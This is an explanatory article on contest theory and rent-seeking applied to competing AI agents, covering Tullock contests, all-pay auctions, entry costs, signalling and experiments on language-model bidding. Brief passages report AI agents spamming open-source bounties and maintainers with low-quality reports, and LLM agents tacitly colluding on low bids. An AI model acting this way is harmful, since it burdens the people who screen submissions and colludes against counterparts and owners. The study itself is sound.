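# Rent-seeking and wasted effort in contests between competing AI agents

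## Contests, prizes and how spending to win becomes waste

In economics, a contest is a competition in which everyone spends money or effort to compete, whether or not they win. Examples include lawsuits, lobbying campaigns, elections and patent races. The contestants' combined spending can equal much of the prize's value, and contest theory is largely about how much they spend and what becomes of it. The theory is decades older than AI agents (software that chooses and carries out actions for a person or firm). But it assumes only that contestants adjust their effort to the cost of trying and the chance of winning, so economists can apply it to agents that pursue the same trade, advertising slot, customer or job.

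A small example comes from open-source software, where companies sometimes post a cash reward, or bounty, for a piece of programming work. Iskhakov (2026), in *Let's talk about AI slop*, describes a $900 bounty that his company, Archestra, offered for adding one feature to its platform. People responded first with plans, questions and attempts, then AI bots (language-model agents) joined in and the discussion grew to 253 comments. *Bot Farms and Dead Repos*, a programmer's blog post, describes another bounty that drew eight competing submissions within 36 hours. Normally only one entrant collects the money, but the others have also spent time and computing power.

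The sponsor offered the $900 before anyone entered. Economists use the word rent for a gain that exists no matter who captures it, so competing for it creates nothing new. Rent-seeking is spending resources to capture a rent instead of producing something. A bounty is a mixed case because the sponsor gets a feature from the first working submission, but an eighth submission that does the same job is mostly an attempt to collect the same $900.

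### Where the idea comes from

The economist Gordon Tullock made the basic argument in 1967, in *The Welfare Costs of Tariffs, Monopolies, and Theft*, while trying to explain why estimates of the harm from monopoly in the United States were suspiciously low, at 0.01 to 0.07 percent of national product. Economists had counted only the sales that high prices prevented. They treated the monopolist's extra profit as a transfer, which moves money from one party to another without using up resources.

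Tullock objected that firms spend money to get and keep monopoly profits. His later account, *The Origin Rent-Seeking Concept* (2003), gives the example of a firm that could earn a monopoly profit of $100 if its rivals left the industry, and that can force them out by spending $99. The firm ends up $1 better off, but its customers pay the full $100, and $99 worth of resources has gone into pushing rivals out. Anne Krueger, who independently reached much the same theory while studying import licences in India and Turkey, gave rent-seeking its name in 1974.

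Theft is a clear example of this waste. The online economics library Econlib points out that if a thief takes ten dollars, the victim loses what the thief gains, so total wealth is unchanged. But the chance to steal draws people out of useful work. Hillman and Long (2017), in *The social cost of contestable benefits*, stress that the loss comes before the theft, while would-be thieves plan and prepare, and that the theft itself only transfers money. Potential victims also spend money on protection, such as locks.

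To compare contests of different sizes, economists divide the contestants' total spending by the value of the prize. This ratio is the dissipation rate, which Dickson, MacKenzie and Sekeris (2022) use in *Rent Dissipation in Simple Tullock Contests*. A rate of 80% means that contestants together spent $800 competing for a $1,000 prize.

### The Tullock contest

In 1980 Tullock supplied a formula for contests in which more effort raises the chance of winning but does not guarantee it. Suppose *n* contestants compete, and contestant *i* spends *x_i*. The probability that *i* wins is

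```
p_i = x_i^r / (x_1^r + x_2^r + ... + x_n^r)
```

The exponent *r* measures how decisive the contest is, meaning how strongly extra effort raises the chance of winning. At *r* = 0, effort makes no difference and the winner is chosen at random. At *r* = 1, the contest is a lottery in which each dollar buys one ticket. Experimenters use this version most, according to Chowdhury, Kovenock and Mukherjee (2024), in *Experimental Research on Contests*. With two contestants, spending twice as much as the rival gives odds of 2 to 1 at *r* = 1 and 4 to 1 at *r* = 2. As *r* grows without limit, the biggest spender's chance of winning approaches 100%.

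How much will each contestant spend? Take the simplest case, in which everyone values the prize at *V*, everyone knows this, each unit of effort costs one dollar, and all choose at the same time. Write *S* for the sum of the rivals' *x_j^r*. A contestant who spends *x* has an expected gain of

```
V * x^r / (x^r + S)  -  x
```

The best choice is the point where one more dollar of spending brings in exactly one more dollar of expected prize. Setting the derivative to zero gives

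```
V * r * x^(r-1) * S / (x^r + S)^2  =  1
```

In a symmetric equilibrium all contestants spend the same amount, and none can do better by changing its own spending alone. Then *S* = (*n* − 1)*x^r*, most of the terms cancel, and what remains is

```
each contestant spends   x   = r(n-1)V / n^2
total spending           n*x = r(n-1)V / n
```

So the dissipation rate is *r*(*n* − 1)/*n*. For a $1,000 prize at *r* = 1:

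| Contestants | Each spends | Total spending | Dissipation rate | Average net gain for each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $250 | $500 | 50% | $250 |
| 5 | $160 | $800 | 80% | $40 |
| 100 | $9.90 | $990 | 99% | $0.10 |

The two-person row is easy to check. If the rival spends $250, spending the same gives an even chance at $1,000, for an expected net gain of $250. Spending $300 raises the chance of winning to about 54.5% but lowers the expected net gain to about $245. Spending $200 lowers it to about $244.

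Total spending can be high even when each contestant spends little. In the hundred-person contest, each entrant spends less than ten dollars, but together they spend nearly the whole prize. Contestants spend less when the contest is less decisive. At *r* = 0.5, every total in the table halves, and total spending never exceeds half the prize, however many contestants enter.

The formula has a limit, and ignoring it caused some confusion. Each contestant's expected gain works out as *V*(*n* − *r*(*n* − 1))/*n*², which is negative once *r* exceeds *n*/(*n* − 1). The ceiling is 2 for two contestants, 1.25 for five, and barely above 1 for a hundred. Put *r* = 3 into the formula with two contestants and it gives total spending of $1,500 for a $1,000 prize. This looks like a prediction that people will burn more than the prize is worth. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1994), in *The solution to the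 Tullock rent-seeking game when R > 2*, showed why it is no such thing. Each contestant would be paying $750 for an even chance at $1,000, and would do better to spend nothing. But if one spends nothing, the other wants to cut its own spending to almost nothing, and then the first wants back in. No fixed amount is stable, so contestants have to vary their spending at random. Because anyone can guarantee a result of at least zero by staying out, expected total spending in equilibrium never exceeds the prize. (People in laboratory experiments do often spend more than the equilibrium amount.)

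Real contestants rarely know how many rivals they face. A programmer who sees a bounty cannot tell how many agents are already working on it. Hillman and Long report that when extra effort brings diminishing returns (*r* below 1), this uncertainty lowers total spending compared with a contest where the number of entrants is known and equal to the average.

### The all-pay auction

The all-pay auction is at the far end of the scale. The contestant who makes the most effort is certain to win, and no contestant gets their effort back, whether they win or lose. A race in which only the fastest entrant gets anything has the same structure, even though it doesn't look like an auction.

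Suppose again that everyone knows what the prize is worth to everyone else. Hillman and Samet (1987), in *Dissipation of contestable rents by small numbers of contenders*, give a short proof that no set of fixed spending amounts is stable, because at least one contestant would always want to change. Anyone who spends something but less than the highest spender will lose, and would do better to spend nothing. If only one contestant spends anything, it could win with less. If several tie at the top, any of them could win outright by adding a dollar, unless they are already spending the full value of the prize, in which case a tie means a loss and they would do better to drop out. If nobody spends anything, anyone could win by spending a dollar.

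The contest is stable when both contestants choose how much to spend at random in a particular way. With two equal contestants and a $1,000 prize, each picks an amount between $0 and $1,000, with all amounts equally likely. Against such a rival, spending $300 wins 30% of the time, so it earns $300 on average, which is what it costs. Any other amount in the range also breaks even on average, so neither contestant has a reason to deviate. Each spends $500 on average, so together they spend an average of $1,000, a dissipation rate of 100%.

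Unlike in the lottery version, expected total spending is $1,000 no matter how many contestants there are. Five contestants would spend an average of $200 each, and a hundred would spend $10 each. *The all-pay auction with complete information* (Baye, Kovenock and de Vries, 1996) found that with three or more equal rivals there are infinitely many other equilibria, in which some contestants stay out some or all of the time, but expected total spending still equals the value of the prize. In a single round between two contestants, the total can be anything from nothing to nearly $2,000, and it exceeds the prize half the time.

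This changes a good deal when the contestants value the prize unequally. Suppose it is worth $1,000 to one and $500 to the other. The weaker contestant will never spend more than $500, so the stronger has no reason to either. In equilibrium, the stronger is equally likely to spend any amount from $0 to $500, and spends $250 on average. The weaker stays out half the time and otherwise chooses in the same way, for an overall average of $125. Expected total spending is therefore $375, which matches the formulas in Kirkegaard (2010), *Incomplete Information and Rent Dissipation in Deterministic Contests*. A lottery contest between the same two gives a similar total, about $333.

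*Politically Contestable Rents and Transfers* (Hillman and Riley, 1989) used this discouragement of weaker rivals to explain why many political contests have so few participants and so little spending. The argument also applies to differences in skill, because a contestant who can produce the same effort at half the cost behaves like one who values the prize twice as much.

The total loss is larger than the $375 spent, because the weaker contestant still wins a quarter of the time. When it does, the prize goes to a party that values it at $500 instead of the one that values it at $1,000. This adds an average loss of $125 per contest.

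It also depends on both sides knowing each other's values, which is a strong assumption. Hillman and Long work through a case in which each of two contestants knows its own value, but knows only that the other's is equally likely to be anything between zero and a maximum. With a maximum of $1,000, the two spend about $333 between them on average, for a prize worth about $667 to the winner. Equal rivals then use up half the prize instead of all of it, and the one who values it more always wins. Kirkegaard found that private values also reverse the effect of a small inequality, so if two contestants start out equal and one becomes slightly stronger, both spend more. In very lopsided contests, the weaker side spends next to nothing in either model. So it seems safe to assume that a large gap discourages the weaker rival, but a small gap could easily have the opposite effect.

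Rent-seekers often spend far less than these models predict. Dickson and colleagues call this the Tullock paradox, because Tullock asked why lobbyists spend so little on such valuable favours. Besides unequal values, proposed explanations include risk aversion and free-riding within interest groups. Dickson and colleagues add that if each extra dollar of prize matters less to contestants than the one before, they may overspend on small prizes and underspend on large ones. Early writers assumed complete dissipation, which let them use the size of the prize as an estimate of the loss. Justifying that assumption requires evidence about the particular contest, but Hillman and Long warn that researchers usually cannot observe the spending.

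### Waste, transfers and useful effort

Even someone who could observe the spending would not know the loss. In the earlier example, five contestants each spend $160 on a $1,000 prize, for a dissipation rate of 80%, but the loss depends on what the $800 consists of.

It might be lobbying material that nobody needed. All $800 is then waste, meaning resources used up in competing that benefit nobody. Or the contestants might hand the money to the official who awards the prize. Baye and colleagues discuss exactly this possibility in their 1996 paper, where a regulator receives the lobbying expenditure as bribes. The contestants are just as much out of pocket, but the $800 still exists and the official has it. This is a transfer, and however objectionable it is, it uses up nothing directly. (It may do so at one remove. A post that attracts bribes becomes a prize in its own right, and people will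 spend resources to get it.)

The $800 might also pay for work that somebody wants. Suppose the five contestants each write a version of a software feature, and the sponsor uses one and learns nothing from the others. Then $160 was useful effort and $640 was waste. If the feature is worth $3,000 to the sponsor, society still gains $2,200, though it would have gained more with a single programmer. The dissipation rate is 80% in all these cases. It measures what the contestants gave up, and a high rate does not by itself show that society lost anything.

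In real contests, the same agent can produce both useful and wasted work. PentesterLab (2026), a security-training company, describes an AI bug-hunting agent that two developers spent five months building. It reported 126 software vulnerabilities. The companies concerned had accepted 77 of them or were still examining them, 35 were duplicates, and 14 were informative only or not applicable. Finding a real flaw is useful whatever the motive, but finding one that somebody else has already reported is mostly not, and these duplicates made up 28% of the total. The counts don't include what each report cost to produce, so they can't be used to calculate a dissipation rate.

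A low dissipation rate can mislead too, because it counts only what the contestants spend. The party awarding the prize has to examine the entries, and what it spends doing so is the screening cost. The software company Elastic received more than 1,390 reports through its bug-bounty programme in the first half of 2026, more than in 2024 and 2025 combined, and built its own AI agent to help sort them. The volunteers who maintain many open-source projects have fewer resources. Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) describes inboxes full of AI-written reports that lack specific details. If a report costs ten cents to generate and takes half an hour to check, the reader bears nearly all of the waste, while the contestants spend close to nothing.

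Some spending produces nothing itself but gives the awarder useful information. A costly signal is an action that reveals quality because it costs better candidates less. The economist Michael Spence developed the idea in 1973, with education as his main example. Suppose a job is worth $1,000 to any applicant, and a demanding test costs a strong applicant $300 in time and effort but would cost a weak one $1,200. Only strong applicants apply, so the employer can identify them without having seen anyone work. Whether the information is worth the $300 depends on how much it improves the employer's choice. If the test cost everyone $300, the employer would learn nothing from it. GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* (2026) describes something close to a signal in the older way of contributing to open-source projects, when newcomers had to join a mailing list, learn its customs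 and format their changes correctly. The effort did not guarantee good work, but most people who made it had engaged seriously with the project. It also kept out some who might have had something to offer.

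## What happens to waste when AI makes effort cheap

The contestants in the worked examples so far paid a dollar for each unit of effort. If AI agents cut that price to ten cents, the waste in a standard Tullock contest stays the same, because the contestants buy ten times as much effort.

To see why, separate effort from spending. Contestant *i* produces *e_i* units of effort, which could be applications, sales pitches or lines of code, at a cost of *c* dollars each, and so spends *x_i* = *c e_i*. Replacing each *e* in the Tullock formula with *x*/*c* gives

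```
e_i^r / (e_1^r + ... + e_n^r)  =  x_i^r / (x_1^r + ... + x_n^r)
```

because *c^r* appears in every term and cancels. In dollars, this is the same contest as before, so contestants spend the same amounts. Corchón, in *The theory of contests*, gives the equilibrium:

```
effort per contestant   e      = r(n-1)V / (n^2 * c)
total spending          n*c*e  = r(n-1)V / n
```

The unit cost appears only in the first line. With a $1,000 prize, two rivals and *r* = 1, each rival produces 250 units when a unit costs $1 and 2,500 units when it costs ten cents. Each spends $250 in both cases, so total spending stays at $500.

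In a Tullock contest, each contestant's chance of winning depends only on their effort relative to the others'. If cheaper effort leads everyone to do ten times as much, their chances stay the same, just as they would if effort were measured in minutes instead of hours.

The only change is the extra 4,500 units, so whether anybody gains depends on whether anybody wants them. Ten times as many tested drug compounds could be worth a lot. Ten times as many lobbying letters are probably worth less than nothing to the person who has to read them. (Part of the $500 may now be the AI company's profit, which is a transfer, so waste can fall somewhat even if spending doesn't.)

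### When only one side has the agent

The result changes if effort becomes cheap for only one rival. In the table below, A and B compete for $1,000 at *r* = 1.

| Cost per unit (A, B) | Units produced (A, B) | Total spending | A's chance of winning | Average net gain (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1, $1 | 250, 250 | $500 | 50% | $250, $250 |
| $0.10, $1 | 826, 83 | $165 | 91% | $826, $8 |
| $0.10, $0.10 | 2,500, 2,500 | $500 | 50% | $250, $250 |

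*Dissipation in Rent-Seeking Contests with Entry Costs* (Cornes and Hartley, 2002) shows that two unequal rivals together spend a share 2*ab*/(*a* + *b*)² of the prize, where *a* and *b* are the amounts of effort A and B each get for a dollar. If A gets 10 units and B gets 1, that share is 20/121, or about 16.5%, so each spends about $83 on a $1,000 prize. B spends little because it is unlikely to win, which leaves A with little need to spend more.

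The low-waste row is unlikely to last, because B can raise its expected gain from $8 to $250 by getting the same agent. Suppose the agent costs $50 to rent. If neither rents it, each expects $250. If only one does, it expects $776 and the other $8. If both do, each expects $200. Each does better by renting, whatever the other does, so both rent and each ends up $50 worse off than if neither had. *Hope, Signals, and Silicon* (2025), a game-theoretic model of the market for pre-doctoral research jobs, has the same structure. Each applicant has good reason to adopt AI, but competition cancels out the productivity gains, and applicants have to do more to keep their place.

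A large field doesn't necessarily raise waste. When one contestant has a tenfold advantage over very many ordinary ones, Cornes and Hartley's formula gives total spending of about $190. But a second contestant with the same advantage is enough to drive out all the ordinary ones. The two leaders produce 5,000 units between them, so an outsider's first unit would cost $1 and add about one chance in 5,000 of winning $1,000, which is worth 20 cents. Total spending rises to $500 with two such leaders and to $900 with ten.

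### Many cheap attempts

Language-model agents can also compete by producing many versions of something and submitting the best. In *Search Contests*, Ozdenoren and Erkurt (2026) study contests of this kind, such as those between firms developing prototypes. Each of *N* players pays *c* for a random draw, sees how good it is, and either submits it or pays to draw again. The best submission wins a prize *W*.

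In equilibrium, each player keeps drawing until it gets a result in the top *Nc*/*W* of all possible results. With two players, a $1,000 prize and draws at $1 each, the cutoff is the top 0.2%, which takes 500 draws on average. At ten cents a draw, it is the top 0.02%, which takes 5,000. Either way, each player spends $500 on average, so together they use up the entire prize, twice as much as in the two-person lottery. This happens because a player who stops with a result exactly at the cutoff is certain to lose to a better submission from the rival, so stopping there is worth nothing. At the cutoff the player is indifferent between stopping and drawing again, so drawing again is worth nothing too.

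The winning entry does improve, which may matter a good deal to the sponsor. The result also depends on players being able to draw as often as they like. With a cap on draws, cheaper draws reduce the waste. If each of two players can draw at most 100 times and can go back to an earlier draw, Ozdenoren and Erkurt's equilibrium condition gives total spending of about $157 when each draw costs a dollar and about $19 when it costs ten cents.

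### Free entry and the judge's bill

AI also lowers the cost of entering a contest in the first place, since an agent can find the opening, read the terms and fill in the form. At *r* = 1, each of *n* contestants expects to gain *V*/*n*² after paying for its effort. More will enter as long as this exceeds the cost of entry, which makes the number of entrants the square root of *V* divided by the entry cost. For a $1,000 prize, with a judge who spends $5 examining each entrant:

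| Entry cost | Entrants | Spending on effort | Spending on entry | Contestants' total | Judge's bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 10 | $900 | $100 | $1,000 | $50 |
| $0.10 | 100 | $990 | $10 | $1,000 | $500 |

Contestants can use up nearly the whole prize whether entry costs are low or high. Cornes and Hartley prove that private spending, including entry costs, approaches the value of the prize as entry costs shrink towards zero, even when contestants differ in ability, provided there are many of each type. If the prize is $1,000 and entry costs just under $250, only two contestants enter. They spend nearly $500 on entry and another $500 on effort, so counting effort alone would miss almost half of the spending.

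The judge's bill rises tenfold, which raises the total cost of the contest from $1,050 to $1,500. The dissipation rate does not include this increase. If entry costs less than 2.5 cents, more than 200 contestants enter and the judge spends more than the prize is worth.

The $5 is only an illustration, and judges can use AI too. In this example, a hundredfold fall in the cost of entry brings ten times as many entrants, so the judge's bill stays at $50 if examining each entry becomes ten times cheaper. Drawing a winner at random would save the judge's time, but with free entry it would not save the contestants' money. Corchón's entry formula at *r* = 0 gives 10,000 entrants at ten cents each, who together spend $1,000.

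### When effort is a signal

In the models discussed so far, the judge learns nothing useful from the effort itself. In hiring and admissions, effort is often a signal that is hard to produce, and cheap AI can change both that difficulty and what the signal reveals. *How Wasteful is Signaling?* (Frankel and Kartik, 2026) calculates how much of the reward is lost to candidates' efforts to prove themselves.

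Each candidate knows their own ability, but the employer sees only a signal, such as a test result or a written application. Frankel and Kartik study the case in which more able candidates choose more demanding signals, so the employer can infer each candidate's exact ability. They define the waste ratio as the cost of a candidate's signal divided by the reward that candidate would get if they could prove their ability for free.

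Two numbers determine this ratio. The first, β, measures how steeply rewards rise. If the employer thinks a candidate is 1% abler, the reward goes up by about β%. The other, σ, measures how much easier signalling is for abler people. Someone who really is 1% abler pays about σ% less for the same signal. The formula is

```
waste ratio  =  β / (β + σ)
```

An example with β = σ = 1 shows where it comes from. Suppose the reward is $100 times perceived ability, and a signal of difficulty *D* costs a candidate *D* dollars divided by their ability. Candidates will be honest only if pretending to be slightly better costs them at least as much as it gains them. Each small step up in perceived ability raises the reward by $100 times the size of the step. A candidate of ability *t* pays only 1/*t* of any extra difficulty, so the required difficulty has to rise by 100*t* times the size of the step.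 Adding up the steps from 0 to 10 gives a difficulty of 100 × 10²/2 = 5,000, so a candidate of ability 10 pays $500 for a reward of $1,000. A candidate of ability 5 faces a difficulty of 1,250 and pays $250 for a reward of $500, so both waste half their reward on signaling.

The general case is the same sum. With a reward of *s*θ^β for ability θ,

```
difficulty required   D(θ) = s * ∫[0 to θ] β t^(β-1) * t^σ dt
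                           = s * β/(β+σ) * θ^(β+σ)
cost to candidate     D(θ) * θ^(-σ) = β/(β+σ) * s * θ^β
```

and dividing the cost by the reward leaves β/(β + σ).

The calculation uses no facts about the task. Suppose a tool halves the cost of writing an application for everyone. The application that used to cost a strong candidate $500 now costs $250, and weaker candidates can afford to imitate it. Strong candidates then have to improve their applications until they cost $500 again. Making the task harder doesn't reduce waste either, for the same reason. Frankel and Kartik apply this to university admission tests, where a harder or easier exam may change how much students prepare without changing the share of the reward they waste.

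More competition raises the waste. When there is one prize, looking abler improves a candidate's chance of being ranked first, and it does so by a larger proportion when there are more rivals. Suppose abilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Against one rival, a candidate of ability 0.9 wins 90% of the time and one of ability 0.8 wins 80% of the time. Against nine rivals, the figures are 39% and 13%, so the same difference in ability nearly triples the chance of winning. In this case β = *N* − 1, and with σ = 1 the waste ratio is (*N* − 1)/*N*, which equals the dissipation rate of the lottery contest. It is 50% for two candidates and 90% for ten. Cutting the number of prizes has a similar effect, because middling candidates no longer have a good chance of winning and being near the top matters more.

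The model doesn't include AI, so applying it to AI is an inference. If AI cuts the cost of signalling by the same percentage for everyone, the waste ratio should not change. If AI mainly helps weaker candidates, σ falls. With β = 1, a fall in σ from 1 to 0.25 raises the waste ratio from 50% to 80%, and at σ = 0.05 the ratio is about 95%. Strong candidates have to do far more to distinguish themselves because their cost advantage is almost gone.

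At σ = 0, the signal takes everyone the same effort, so it no longer separates strong candidates from weak ones. The equilibrium behind the formula disappears, and candidates may well stop sending a signal that employers don't believe. The waste ratio is therefore highest just before the signal fails. After that, candidates may save the effort, but the employer loses the information, which may have been worth more than the waste. Economists have measured such a loss for cover letters on the job site Freelancer.com. AI could also raise σ, if strong candidates used a tool much better than weak ones did. At σ = 3, only 25% of the reward is wasted.

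### When contestants work on what the judge measures

*Performance Manipulation* (Qiu, Yu and Xu, 2026) includes AI directly in its model of a contest. Contestants can put in creative effort, which produces more for more able people, or mechanistic effort, which is routine work that is equally productive for everyone and becomes more productive as AI improves. The judge sees only total performance.

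When AI is weak, everyone does some creative work, and the ranking reflects ability. Once AI is capable enough, even the most able contestants do best with routine work alone. Any level of performance then takes everyone the same effort, so the ranking gives no information about ability, as in the σ = 0 case. At intermediate levels of AI capability, weaker contestants become indistinguishable from each other, while stronger ones can still be identified.

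Competition also affects what people work on. Weaker contestants put more effort into routine work, but no more into creative work, than someone working alone for an ordinary return on performance. Qiu and colleagues call this performance manipulation. Stronger contestants don't do it, because competition leads them to put more effort into creative work too.

Qiu and colleagues drew their evidence from 28 competitions held between 2010 and 2021 on Kaggle, a site where people compete to build the most accurate predictive models. They had a language model count the creative and routine techniques in about 1,500 published scripts. In their regressions, expert coders used roughly 50% more creative techniques than others, but about the same number of routine ones. This fits the weak-AI case, but it can't show that the signal fails when AI is strong, because all the competitions took place before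 ChatGPT. Only about 3% of entries had public code, and people who publish their code may not be typical.

They advise testing for creative work and giving more of the prize money to the top performers. The second part does not directly contradict Frankel and Kartik's finding that fewer prizes mean more waste, because Frankel and Kartik treat all signalling effort as waste, while the creative effort that bigger top prizes bring out is useful to the sponsor. The advice to test for creativity depends on AI being much better at routine work than at creative work. If AI can do the creative part too, a redesigned test may only delay the point at which the ranking stops revealing ability.

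### The case for cheap agents

Much of what agents do is not a contest for a fixed prize. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, expect agents to make markets work better by researching products and checking prices for their owners. If an agent finds someone a suitable fridge in a minute instead of an hour, the time saved is a real gain. If it also gets $40 off the price, the $40 is a transfer from the seller. Better-informed buyers also make sellers compete harder, which can lower prices for all buyers.

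Hadfield and Koh warn, though, that if everyone's agent searches at once, congestion could cancel the benefit of easier search. They also discuss a model of matching by Annie Liang in which AI stand-ins can search an unlimited pool of possible partners but represent their owners slightly inaccurately. When enough different traits matter, people do better by meeting just two candidates in person. In bargaining, an owner can gain by choosing an agent that is less eager to agree. But Hadfield and Koh warn that if everyone does this, owners could keep choosing tougher agents until the gains from trade are gone. So even here, some of the effort AI saves may go into competing over who gets what.

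The pessimistic contest results assume a fixed prize. Corchón also considers prizes that grow with total effort, but even then, cheaper effort may leave the contestants no better off. Suppose two rivals compete at *r* = 1 for a prize that starts at $1,000 and grows by five cents for every unit of effort either makes. If effort costs a dollar a unit, they spend $526 in total and the prize ends up worth $1,026. If it costs ten cents, they spend $1,000 and the prize ends up worth $1,500. Their combined gain is $500 in both cases. Cheaper effort creates a net gain here only if people outside the contest benefit, such as customers who get a better product.

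Linear cost is a better assumption for software than for people. A person's tenth hour of work in a day is usually harder than the first, while an agent's thousandth attempt may cost no more than its first. When the cost of effort rises with its square, the contest is equivalent to one with linear costs and half the decisiveness. *Generalized Multidimensional Contests with Asymmetric Players* (2026) uses this conversion for the more general case of several battles at once. Two rivals in a lottery contest for $1,000 then spend $250 between them instead of $500. If agents replace human effort with effort that has a constant cost per unit, total spending could double, even though each unit is much cheaper.

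The effect of cheaper effort also depends on how effort turns into a chance of winning. *Success functions in large contests* (2024) includes a model with very many contestants, in which luck adds to or subtracts from each contestant's effort and cost again rises with the square of effort. In this model, halving the cost of every level of effort doubles the share of the prizes that contestants spend. Cheaper effort can therefore increase waste when absolute differences in effort matter. Spending stays constant in the Tullock contest because only the ratio of efforts matters there.

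Equal access is the assumption most likely to fail at first, when one firm has a much better agent than its rivals. Total spending then falls because the rivals can't keep up. The assumption becomes more realistic once they can rent the same model.

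## How language-model agents behave in contest games

The equilibrium figures in the earlier examples assume that each contestant responds as well as possible to the others, but people in laboratory experiments often don't. Chowdhury and colleagues report that participants regularly spend more than the equilibrium amount in Tullock lotteries and in all-pay auctions with three or more players. The evidence for two-player all-pay auctions is less clear, and some experiments found no overspending. Bids in all-pay auctions also tend to bunch near the bottom and top of the range, whereas the equilibrium for two equal rivals spreads them evenly.

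The usual explanations for why people overspend in contests include mistakes, impulsiveness, enjoyment of winning for its own sake, a wish to finish ahead of the rival, and slow learning when luck hides whether a choice was good. Practice usually reduces overspending in simple contests, but it did not in some multi-stage ones. Mistakes and slow learning could also affect software. Enjoyment of winning seems less likely to, although a model trained on human writing might imitate its effects.

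For a sense of scale, Ferraz and Houf (2026), in *Opposite effects of human and optimising-machine labels on escalation*, ran a live all-pay auction with 1,395 people. Two players competed for 100 points by raising a shared price in steps of 5, and both paid their own last bid. Each pair played 30 rounds. The median pair had an average closing price of 50 points. The loser's bid comes on top of that, so such a pair spent between 50 and 100 points a round, which is no more than the single-round equilibrium predicts. But 14.2% of pairs had an average price above 100 points, and 3.8% averaged 200 or more. (In about two-thirds of the pairs, one player was a trained AI agent.)

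Bidding can get that far through a series of small raises. Suppose the highest bid is 100 and a player has bid 95. Giving up loses 95 points. Raising to 105 risks 10 more points and wins 100 if the rival gives up, so raising is better than giving up if the chance that the rival gives up is above 10%. The rival then faces the same choice.

### The missing comparison

Nobody seems to have published an experiment in which people and language models play the same Tullock contest or all-pay auction. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (Teo, 2026) reviewed 15 studies that compare the two in strategic games and found none on either contest. Teo expects language models to spend close to the equilibrium amount because their training data contain worked solutions to well-known games that they can reproduce. If so, a model in the two-person lottery for $1,000 would spend the equilibrium $250, while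 people would spend more.

Ferraz and Houf's experiment, published four months after Teo's review, comes closest to filling the gap, but its agents are small neural networks that learned from about 104,000 recorded human actions. Playing against one lowered the median price by about 9 points. It also reduced the share of pairs in which both players made a profit, from 14.9% of human pairs to 5.1% of pairs with an agent. Two people sometimes settled into taking turns winning at a low price, but the agents seldom did, probably because both players had profited in only 28 of the 206 human pairs they learned from.

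The description people read of their opponent also affected the median price, whoever the opponent really was. Reading that it was or might be a human raised the median by 6.7 points, and reading that it might be a machine trained to play optimally lowered it by 8.8. Calling it just "an AI" had no detectable effect. How much people spend against agents may therefore depend partly on how a company describes those agents.

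Two larger comparisons include contests but don't show whether language models overspend in them. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) compares 25 models on 38 games, including an all-pay auction. Its headline results combine the auction with other competitive games in a single index, on which all the models score between 0.28 and 0.38. The round-by-round data are public, so someone could calculate a dissipation rate from them. *Not Yet* (Dagaev, Ivanov and colleagues, 2026) reports tournaments in which two candidates each divide 100 campaign trips among nine states, and the one who sends more trips to a state wins it. People took all top ten places in both tournaments that included language models. Each state works like a small all-pay auction, but unused trips are worth nothing, so the game measures how well contestants allocate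 their trips and can't show whether they overspend.

The most direct test of language models in an all-pay setting is an old, informal one from a hackathon in October 2023. In *Exploring multi-agent interactions in the dollar auction*, Broadley and Huang had pairs of GPT-3.5 agents bid for a dollar in five-cent steps, with the loser also paying its bid. The agents rarely bid above a dollar, but 20 of the 50 games never finished, mostly because the agents kept talking without placing a bid. Some of the apparent restraint may therefore have been confusion.

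### A Tullock contest under another name

The evidence on the Tullock contest is better. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026) studies a version of it, though not under that name, in which agents bid for shares of a network's capacity. Each agent pays its bid and receives a share equal to its bid divided by the total of all bids. This is the Tullock formula at *r* = 1, except that each agent gets a guaranteed share of the prize instead of a chance of winning all of it. There are two agents, and the whole capacity is worth 2 to each, so each bids 0.5 in equilibrium.

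When the prompt told agents to maximise their profit for the current round only, they converged on the equilibrium, as Teo's argument predicts. A second prompt told them that if they all lowered their bids by the same factor, they would keep the same shares and pay less. It also advised them to signal cooperation with a low bid and to punish a rival that took advantage. With this prompt, bids fell to 0.1 and 0.2 within a few rounds.

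| Bids | Total spending | Dissipation rate | Profit of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 (equilibrium) | 1.0 | 50% | 0.50, 0.50 |
| 0.1, 0.2 (early in the cooperative run) | 0.3 | 15% | 0.57, 1.13 |
| 0.1, 0.1 (the first agent's aim) | 0.2 | 10% | 0.90, 0.90 |

The low bids are weak evidence of a natural tendency to collude, since the prompt more or less explained how to do it. They do show that a model can follow such advice without communicating directly with its rival. The arrangement is also fragile, because an agent whose rival bids 0.1 could raise its profit from 0.90 to about 1.21 by bidding 0.35.

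### Bidding in ordinary auctions

In an ordinary auction, the loser pays nothing and the winner's payment is a transfer to the seller, so bidding too much or too little is only weak evidence about waste. It does show whether models make the same errors as people. The second-price auction is a good test of this because the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid, and the best strategy is to bid what the item is worth. A bidder who goes higher risks winning at a loss, while one who goes lower may miss a bargain.

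People tend to bid too much in auctions where the best bid is the item's value. *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (Shah, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) compares five language models with people on this kind of task. In one of the human experiments it uses as a benchmark, about half of bids matched the value and about 40% exceeded it. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama-3-8B mostly bid below value, while Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to overbid, as people do. GPT-5-mini, the only one that reasons at length before answering, bid almost exactly the value. The models that underbid may have carried over a strategy from first-price auctions, where winners pay their own bids and bidding below value is correct. Shah and colleagues had to reconstruct the human bids from published summary statistics, so the direction of the differences between models and people is more reliable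 than their size.

Models can also overpay. When an item is worth the same to everyone but nobody knows its exact value, the winner is often the bidder who overestimated it most. All five models showed this "winner's curse" and, like people, showed it more in first-price than in second-price auctions. *How LLMs Reshape Equilibrium* reports the same problem for ChatGPT and DeepSeek agents, which bid too aggressively when their own estimates were high.

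In *Cattle Trade* (2026), a benchmark based on a game of bluffing and bidding, DeepSeek V3.2 raised its bid from 10 to 850 over 49 rounds while every other player passed. It may have mistaken its own bid for a rival's, but we can't rule out from one game that it valued the card highly or predicted that another player would bid again. People also bid against themselves. In Ferraz and Houf's auction, slightly more than half of what the typical participant added to the price came from raises made while already in the lead.

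### Escalation

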